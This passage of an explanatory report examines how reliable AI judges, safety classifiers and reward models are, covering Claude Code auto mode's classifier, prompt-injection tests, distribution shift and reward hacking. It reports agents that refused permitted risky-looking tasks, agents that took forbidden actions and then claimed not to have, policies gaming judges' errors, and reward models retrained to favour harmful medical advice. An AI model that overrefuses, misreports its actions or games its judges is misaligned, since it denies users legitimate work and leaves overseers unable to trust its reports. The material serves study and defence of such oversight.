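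Yang and colleagues also separated how risky an action looks from whether the user permits it. They wrote four versions of each task using the same tools: an ordinary permitted task, a permitted task that looks risky, a forbidden task that looks routine, and an openly harmful task. The judge's risk scores were within one point of people's in 99.4% of comparisons on openly harmful tasks and 93.1% on forbidden tasks that looked routine. This suggests that a judge is less reliable at assessing risk when the risk depends on permission.

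Agents deciding on their own actions often relied on how risky a task looked. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Some of those failures may reflect a lack of skill, although the task versions were designed to be similarly demanding.

Adding a separate check on each tool call didn't solve this. With GuardAgent, a system that writes a program to check an agent's actions, all four agents tested got better at avoiding forbidden actions. But the share of permitted, risky-looking tasks they completed fell by more than 10 percentage points for two agents and changed little for the other two. A developer who measures only the dangerous actions blocked would see the improvement and miss this drop.

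Correcting an agent's reasoning before it acts can make the agent both safer and more useful. Yang and colleagues trained a model to do this, using examples of both unsafe actions and needless refusals. Across ten setups, completion of permitted tasks that looked risky rose by 18.2 points on average, and avoidance of forbidden actions rose by 5.4.

### Knowing when not to act

An action can be wrong even when nobody has forbidden it, for example because the request is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues list eight reasons for an agent to hold back:

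- The request lacks essential information, such as which patient's record to send.
- It is ambiguous.
- It contains contradictory requirements.
- The action has high stakes, and it isn't clear that the user intends it.
- The agent lacks the tools to do it.
- An essential tool fails.
- The evidence conflicts, as when a user and a calendar give different times for a meeting.
- A new danger emerges during the task.

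The first five can show up before the agent does anything, while the last three emerge only as it works.

In each of 263 pairs of tasks, an agent should go ahead with one version, while the other contains a single reason to stop. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them well designed. Their ratings support the labels on the tasks, but they don't measure how well an AI judge agrees with people about an agent's response.

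The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Average success ranged from 67% of pairs when the agent lacked a tool to 28% when the evidence conflicted. An agent can find a missing tool by checking a list, but to spot conflicting evidence it must notice that two plausible statements can't both be true. These models were choosing their own actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges built on them.

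The study also shows why a judge should check the agent's actions as well as its account of them. In 115 runs, the agent took an action it should have withheld and then claimed not to have taken it. An AI judge that read only the final response accepted the claim every time. A simple program that searched the log for the forbidden action caught 98 of these runs. It missed the other 17 because those tasks were only requests for information, so it had no action to look for.

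The models refused about as often in tasks that involved a change (63.0%) as in tasks that only asked for information (62.0%). A developer who wants a judge to be stricter about irreversible actions should therefore tell it so explicitly and test whether it complies.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode applies many of these distinctions. It treats four classes of action differently, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and its August 2026 announcement.

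| Class of action | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | Reading and searching files | Runs without a check by the classifier |
| Allowed inside the project | Editing the project's files | Runs without a check, since the user can review changes in version control |
| Sent to the classifier | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | The classifier allows or blocks each action |
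| Never approved | Sending code or secrets to an outside destination | The user must run it personally or leave auto mode |

Users can add their own narrow rules to the first class. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The last class still depends on the classifier, which can block an action only if it identifies the action as a leak.

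The classifier checks an action against more than twenty blocking rules, then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised it. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool outputs from the classifier, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Including them made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Hiding the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

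When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns control to a person. If the agent is running where nobody can respond, the process stops.

### What auto mode gets wrong

The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured its errors on three sets of actions when it introduced the system. The intervals in the last row are calculated from the published rates.

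| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| 95% interval, both stages | 0.3–0.5% | 9–30% | 4–7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 in 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. At that 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent that takes 200 ordinary actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, assuming errors are independent. This is why auto mode lets the agent continue after a block.

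The most important figure in the table, the 17% miss rate for overreaching actions, is also the least certain. It comes from 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The simple formula for a confidence interval puts the true rate between 7% and 28%, while the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, puts it between roughly 9% and 30%.

The interval covers only chance variation. All 52 cases come from Anthropic employees' sessions in which someone refused the action or a later review flagged it, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. The miss rate on new cases could be higher.

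In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It treated a general request, or earlier approval of a similar action, as permission for something more drastic. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Permission is easier to judge when the request states a clear limit. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt because the mismatch was visible from the request and the action alone.

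### The study of 1,053 testers

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, testers stopped 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

Attention seems to explain part of the difference. According to Anthropic, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue doesn't affect a judge's performance, which is an advantage when thousands of safe requests surround one dangerous one.

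The study is limited because a company was testing its own product in an artificial environment, and the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't distinguish people who never read the requests from people who sometimes do.

The choice of commands also favoured the classifier. The commands' danger was obvious from their text, so the study largely avoided the questions about consent that caused most of the examined misses. The study is good evidence that the classifier beats people clicking out of habit when the danger is obvious, but it provides little evidence about actions whose danger depends on what the user authorised.

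The study also did not test careful review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. People may review plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in experience or in the type of work. A model graded the harm and how explicitly the user had requested it, so the comparison depends on another AI judge making the same difficult judgement about consent.

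Two outside firms tested the system with Anthropic's involvement. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Of these, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

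The other test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured how often prompt injection succeeds. Prompt injection is the planting of malicious instructions in material an agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models running without auto mode.

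The same test is more informative about the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automatic review. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the test. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, which could perform differently.

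## How far does a test result extend beyond what was tested?

A test shows how well one version of a judge matched certain raters on a certain sample. Developers nearly always want to use the judge on other material, and the result applies there only if that material resembles the sample in the ways that affect the judge's errors. Researchers call a difference between the test material and the material in use *distribution shift*.

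### From short answers to long ones

Suppose a developer tests a judge on one model's answers of about 50 words and finds that it agrees with people 85% of the time. The developer then switches to a model that writes 400-word answers. The judge may have relied on a shortcut, such as preferring the answer with more detail. This shortcut works when answers are so short that extra detail is usually useful, but in a long answer the extra detail may be padding.

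The judge is also more likely to make at least one mistake on a long answer. If it judges each claim correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every claim right in 91% of answers with three claims, but only 47% of answers with 25.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferred answers average 56 tokens (words or word fragments) in one public dataset about helpfulness and 389 in another. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of pairs in the first dataset, but in only 34% in RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness. A judge that always chose the longer answer would do better than chance on the first dataset and much worse than chance on RAIL.

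*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and even less accurate on unfamiliar answers. The models' confidence matched their accuracy least closely when answers differed only moderately from familiar ones, a shift that a developer may not notice.

Length is only one of the things that can change:

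- the topic, as when a judge tested on billing questions starts to grade questions about data protection
- the style, such as a move from plain paragraphs to headings and lists
- the language
- the policy that writes the answers
- the judge itself, if the developer edits its prompt or the supplier updates the model
- the users, whose standards may differ from those of the raters in the test

The last two are easy to miss because the answers can look the same as before. For example, GPT-4 agreed more often with lay people than with dietitians, so opening a service to professionals could take a judge outside its domain even if the text it grades doesn't change.

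### What happens when the dataset changes

Le and colleagues trained each reward model on one public dataset, using that dataset's own labels, and tested it on others of the same general kind. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness. The table shows the accuracy of their larger Llama models on the helpfulness datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
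|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower when tested on Anthropic Helpful. About 7 of those points reflect a harder test, since even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there. The other 12 or so come from training on different data.

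The study is mainly about *weak-to-strong* training, which imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small "teacher" model learned from half of a dataset's labels and then labelled the other half. A larger "student" model learned only from the teacher's labels.

With the simplest training method, all six Llama students beat their teachers on the dataset they had trained on, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, but only three of the six Qwen students did. In 23 of 24 tests on other datasets, the student did at least as well as its teacher. The advantage often carried over, but in some cases it disappeared. For example, one Llama student gained 3.1 points on Anthropic Harmless but nothing on RAIL.

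But beating the teacher shows little when the teacher also does badly on the new dataset. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where its teacher scored 53.0%.

On average, student models trailed a large model trained directly on the test dataset's labels by 1.0 point on familiar data and 6.4 points on unfamiliar data. Training the large model on the original dataset's own labels still left 5.2 of those 6.4 points, so better labels would have recovered little of the loss.

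Le and colleagues reduced the average loss to 5.5 points by penalising the student for moving its internal representations too far from those of the original language model. The penalty raised the Llama student's score on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. The Qwen student trained the same way on HelpSteer3 slightly outperformed its teacher on that dataset, but scored 2.6 points below the teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

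The datasets differ in prompts, answer styles and labelling methods (UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4), so the study can't show which difference keeps results on one dataset from holding on another. It does show that "helpfulness" is too broad a class for one test to cover, so a developer who has validated a reward model on one helpfulness dataset still has to test it on another.

### How narrow retraining can spread

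A judge can also change while the material stays the same, for example when a developer retrains it to fix a weakness in one area. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for an extreme case called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on harmful examples from a narrow area makes a model favour harm in other areas too.

Researchers took two public Skywork reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B, and trained copies of each on 1,000 pairs of answers to either medical or financial questions. In each pair, one answer gave sound advice and the other gave plausible but harmful advice of similar length, with the harmful answer labelled as better. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department, while the sound one says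 a medical professional should see the child that day.

Puri and Prakash then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, careers and home safety. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed by recognising the first one's style. Neither reward model ever preferred the harmful answer before retraining, and the table shows how often they did afterwards. The Qwen averages in the first two rows are calculated from the results for each domain.

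| Training and test | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training, seven other domains | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Financial training, seven other domains | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| Medical training, general questions | 16.9% | 23.7% |
| Financial training, general questions | 36.9% | 51.0% |

The general questions, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly, didn't ask for expert advice. The two models behaved similarly in the advice domains, but on general questions the reversal spread further in the Qwen-based model.

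A standard benchmark would barely have revealed the problem. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model lost about 5 points overall and the Qwen-based model about 3. Even after learning to prefer harmful advice, the Llama-based model scored higher than the original Qwen-based one. The safety scores fell more, by 7 to 12 points, but not enough to suggest that the models now preferred harmful advice in most cases.

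Retraining on harmless data also had side effects. Puri and Prakash trained other copies on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the labels favoured the politer one. These copies preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the advice pairs for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. In the Llama-based model, the average score gap between sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3. A developer who releases answers above a fixed score would have to choose a new cutoff after such retraining.

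The scores shrank because of how the reward model computes them. It represents the end of an answer as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and gives a higher score the closer the arrow points to a fixed direction. In the original Llama-based model, the average arrow was 77.9° from that direction for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Politeness training reduced this gap from about 15° to 1.2° but kept the sound answers ahead. Harmful training also reduced the gap, then put the harmful answers ahead by 1.1° to 1.4°. Most of the reduction happened within the first 10 of 63 training steps, before the preference reversed. This suggests that narrow retraining can make a reward model's judgements easy to reverse with a small further change, although the study doesn't prove that the gap has to shrink first.

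Puri and Prakash deliberately retrained reward models on reversed labels, so their figures don't estimate the damage from ordinary updates. They also ran most versions of the experiment only once, on two models from the same developer. Still, a developer who retrains a judge on medical answers should retest it on legal and financial ones as well.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A developer can't label every new case to check whether the judge still works, but some signals can show that a case is unfamiliar. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed using such signals to decide when to defer to a person.

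One signal is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same answer. The models may have learned from different parts of the data, or from the same data with different random starting points. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures their disagreement as the standard deviation of their scores. For K models with scores r₁ to r_K and an average score of r̄, the usual sample formula is:

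disagreement = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

Suppose five reward models score one answer 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another answer −0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Both answers average 2.0, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the first and 1.94 for the second. The developer has much less reason to trust the second average.

This calculation only makes sense if the models' scores are comparable. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model may score every answer to a prompt five points higher than another model does, even though both rank the answers the same way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A developer whose models are already trained can instead compare the difference between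 each model's scores for the same two answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues also show why an ordinary test can miss this disagreement. For each task and size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models, with five random seeds each. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

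Some disagreement between reward models is normal even on ordinary material. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) had ten reward models score the preferred answers in four parts of RewardBench. The median variance was above 3 in every part (a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points). The ten models shared one underlying network and differed only in their final scoring layers, so fully separate models might disagree more. A developer should therefore measure disagreement on the validated sample first, and treat a new case as unfamiliar only if the models disagree on it more than they do on, say, 95% of that sample.

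### Why an ensemble can be confidently wrong

Low disagreement within an ensemble of reward models doesn't show that a case resembles their training data. Suppose all the training answers are between 50 and 150 words long, and people slightly prefer the longer ones. Every model in the ensemble may learn that longer is better. If so, they will all give a high score to 2,000 words of padding, because the training data has no examples showing where that rule stops working.

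Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of reward models. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data used a list format, but roughly half of the trained policy's answers did. Most members of the ensemble gave lists higher scores, so averaging didn't correct the bias. They explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

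Using more varied reward models in an ensemble helps somewhat. When an ensemble chose the best of several summaries, its choices beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time if the members had different pretraining and 87.3% if they shared it. A single reward model's choices won 85.3% of the time. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

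However, different pretraining can't correct mistakes in the labels. Puri and Prakash trained two reward models from different base models on the same reversed labels, and both preferred harmful advice in most pairs. An ensemble of the two would usually have agreed on the wrong answer.

### Distance from the tested material

A developer can also measure how far a new answer is from the validation sample. The reward model's internal representation of an answer is a list of numbers, h. If μ is the average of these lists over the validation sample, the *cosine distance* is:

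distance = 1 − (h · μ) / (‖h‖ × ‖μ‖)

The distance is 0 if h and μ point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. As with disagreement, the developer can set a limit based on the distances within the validated sample. If the judge is available only through an API that hides its internal representations, the developer can instead use a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers.

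A single average may describe a mixed sample badly. If half the validated answers are short legal notes and half are long recipes, their average may resemble neither. Measuring the distance to each type separately avoids this problem.

Distance from the training data and disagreement within an ensemble can also rank policies' outputs in opposite orders. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared the outputs of policies with the data used to train the reward models. Policies trained more conservatively produced outputs closer to that data, but the ensemble disagreed more about them. The paper compared whole policies, so its result doesn't show how often the two measures conflict on single answers. A developer who can measure both should treat a case as unfamiliar if either exceeds its limit.

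Neither signal can detect a change in what people want. If the users change but the answers don't, both measurements stay exactly the same.

### A continuing human sample

Only new human labels can reveal such a change. Every week, the developer can have people label a small random sample of current cases, then compare how often the judge agrees with them to how often it agreed in the original test. The sample has to include cases on which the judge seems confident, because these will include the errors that the models in an ensemble share.

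Suppose agreement was 85% in the original test and people now label 50 cases a week. One week's figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a drop to 78% may be chance. Four weeks of labels give 200 cases and reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. If the developer investigates whenever the four-week figure is below 80%, a real drop to 75% has about a 95% chance of triggering an investigation.

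False alarms will still occur. If agreement stays at 85%, each four-week sample has roughly a 2% chance of falling below 80%, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about one in four. After an alarm, the developer should therefore check a larger sample before withdrawing the judge.

When a judge's agreement with people falls, having two people label some of the same cases can help identify the cause. If the two people also agree with each other less than before, the cases may have become harder or the instructions may no longer fit them. If they still agree with each other but the judge now agrees less with both, the problem is more likely to be the judge.

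### How to draw the boundaries

These signals work best if the developer has already decided which cases belong together. The following steps draw the boundaries of a judge's domain:

1. Define the classes before looking at any results. Use features that are known before the judge gives its verdict, such as language, topic, length and the model that wrote the answer, so that a program can assign new cases to a class.
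2. Draw a separate random sample from each class, with enough items to test that class alone.
3. Set the level of agreement the judge must reach, and correct for the number of classes tested.
4. Merge two classes only if the judge performs similarly on both and makes the same kinds of errors.
5. List the events that will require a new test.

When a developer chooses which classes of items to trust a judge on after seeing the test results, lucky scores look like real strengths. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time in each of 20 classes, and the developer tests 50 items per class, the highest-scoring class will typically show about 90% agreement by luck.

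Testing many classes creates a similar problem even if the developer defines them in advance. If a judge falls just short of the standard in all 20 classes, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which allows each test only a 0.25% chance of a false pass. The judge then needs a higher score or a larger sample to pass.

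The lack of a significant difference between two classes is not enough to justify merging them, because small samples often fail to reveal real differences. The developer should set the largest acceptable difference in advance, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. The developer should also compare the direction of the errors, because a judge that is too lenient on one class and too harsh on the other may agree with human judgement equally often on both, even though the two classes need different corrections.

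A judge should be tested again after changes such as a new version, an edit to its prompt, a new policy, or a new language or group of users, and after an alarm from the continuing sample. If the judge is retrained, every class should be tested again.

### An example with four classes

Suppose a developer's judge approves short and long answers from two chatbots, A and B. The developer can pay for 1,800 human labels, enough for 600 items with three labels each, and plans to test the judge on 400 items now and keep 200 for later.

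The standard is strong evidence that the judge matches the majority of the three raters more than 80% of the time. Correcting for testing four classes lowers the error rate allowed for each from 5% to 5% / 4 = 1.25%. In a class with 100 items, the judge then has to match the majority on at least 90, rather than the 87 needed without the correction.

| Class | Share of use | Items if sampled in proportion | Items if split equally | Matches in 100 items | Result |
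|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 60% | 240 | 100 | 94 | Pass |
| A, long | 20% | 80 | 100 | 91 | Pass |
| B, short | 15% | 60 | 100 | 93 | Pass |
| B, long | 5% | 20 | 100 | 78 | Fail |

The judge's overall agreement, weighted by use, is 92%, which hides its failure on B's long answers. Sampling in proportion to use would have given that class only 20 items, and the judge would have had to match the majority on all 20 to pass. An equal split tests each class properly, and people can keep reviewing B's long answers.

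The developer decided beforehand to merge classes only if the judge's agreement on them differed by less than 10 points. The judge did 1 point better on A's short answers than on B's, with a 95% interval from 6 points worse to 8 points better. The developer can merge these two classes if the judge's errors on them are also of the same kind. The judge did 3 points better on A's short answers than on its long ones, but the interval for that difference runs from 4 points worse to just over 10 points better, so A's long answers stay separate.

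That leaves two approved classes. The 200 items in reserve are enough to test each once more with 100 items, but the continuing sample needs its own budget. The approval covers only overall agreement. If either class could contain rare but dangerous answers, 100 items are too few to show that the judge catches them.

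## Does a judge stay reliable when a model is trained against it?

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary outputs often becomes less reliable once a developer trains a policy to raise the judge's score, because the training makes whatever the judge overrates more common. The judge's score, called the *proxy score*, can keep rising after the *gold score*, a better measure of quality, has levelled off or begun to fall. This is overoptimisation, often called reward hacking.

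### Why training finds a judge's errors

Suppose a judge gives top marks to any answer that ends by claiming to meet every requirement, and the policy ends one answer in 1,000 this way. A developer who checks the judge against human judgement on 300 random answers has a 74% chance of seeing no such answers, so the check will probably miss the flaw.

The developer then has the policy write 1,000 answers to a single prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-n* selection. There is a 63% chance that at least one answer has the flawed ending, and if so, an answer with that ending wins. An error that affects 0.1% of ordinary answers now decides most of the selections, even though the judge hasn't changed.

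Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it changes the policy itself. It makes high-scoring answers more likely, so after enough training the policy may end nearly every answer this way. The judge's agreement with people on the original answers is then a poor guide to how well it grades the new ones.

### The 2022 scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, whose labels would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy model's score and measured how the gold model's score changed as optimisation continued.

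They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original. To calculate it, you take each answer the new policy writes, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If the policy hasn't changed, the KL divergence is 0. If it now writes only a kind of answer that it used to write 1% of the time, and the relative probabilities of those answers haven't changed, every ratio is 100 and the KL divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.6 (natural logarithm).

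For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Gao and colleagues set the original policy's score to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a measures the initial improvement, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy reward model and its training data, and the researchers fitted them separately for each method.

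In best-of-n selection with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b) = 2, which means a KL divergence of 4 and a choice among about 150 answers. For simplicity, the table assumes that the proxy score equals d. In the experiments, the proxy score eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line didn't fit it well.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Proxy score (d) | Gold score |
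|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing among 60,000 answers gives about the same quality as choosing among four, but the proxy score is four times as high. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the extra selection had improved the answers. The range in the table is realistic, since Gao and colleagues chose their formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

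For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, or a KL divergence of about 7.4. The formula doesn't work close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve a similar improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

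Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Developers often keep the policy close to the original by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't give a better gold score at any given distance from the original policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

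Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain a falling gold score. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 3 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 1.5 points above the mean in quality, and answers that score 6 points above will average 3 points above. Half of the apparent gain is error, but quality still rises with the proxy score. A fall requires another kind of error, such as a judge badly overrating certain unusual answers.

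### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that the largest achievable gain is roughly:

gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

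Here σ is the spread of gold scores among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(pM) limits the gain.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons (M) and p is 1%, so pM = 100 and log(pM) ≈ 4.6. If the developer allows a KL divergence of only 2, the policy can't use all the information about quality in the comparisons. Allowing 8 can't raise the achievable gain further, and the extra optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. To make good use of a KL divergence of 9.2, twice log(pM), the developer would need a million comparisons, and the largest achievable gain would rise by only 41%.

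Nobody can measure p directly, so the formula is more useful for adjusting the limit on optimisation as data grows than for setting the initial limit. It suggests that collecting more labels allows only a little more optimisation.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs of answers labelled by that model. For each proxy, they found the best gold score achievable by using it to choose among up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score as M, the number of comparisons, grew. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on M explained only 57.1%. These results show that returns diminish sharply, but they don't settle the exact formula. Most of the results for the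 larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly.

The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. They did not train a policy or use human labels, and they name both as the next things to test.

### Training against a judge with a rubric

Three experiments from 2026 trained policies against AI judges that apply a rubric, with the weighted share of criteria met as the reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The training judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold standard.

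The researchers first compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts in each field. The panel members' macro F1 was between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini, the cheap judge, scored 76.3 and 74.5. On this evidence, GPT-4o-mini looks only slightly worse than the others.

The difference was much larger during training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini at about the same rate in medicine.

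The medical policies showed the same pattern on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that.

The policies exploited fairly simple mistakes. In about a third of the 53,447 false credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it credited something the answer only implied, and in most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models' mixes of mistakes were nearly the same.

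A policy can also exploit what a rubric leaves out, so a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so longer answers could earn more credit even as they became less accurate.

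The stronger judge reduced the damage. Overall quality, as rated without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points in medicine instead of 2.26, and by 0.31 in science instead of 1.65.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's errors a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted the errors themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The proxy score was the judge's normal score plus a 0.5 bonus if the answer contained a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, warm phrases, self-praise and a fixed structure.

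The gap between the proxy score and the normal score was therefore half the share of answers with the feature, so it could not exceed 0.5. The researchers counted reward hacking as starting at the step where this gap reached about 0.1 and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

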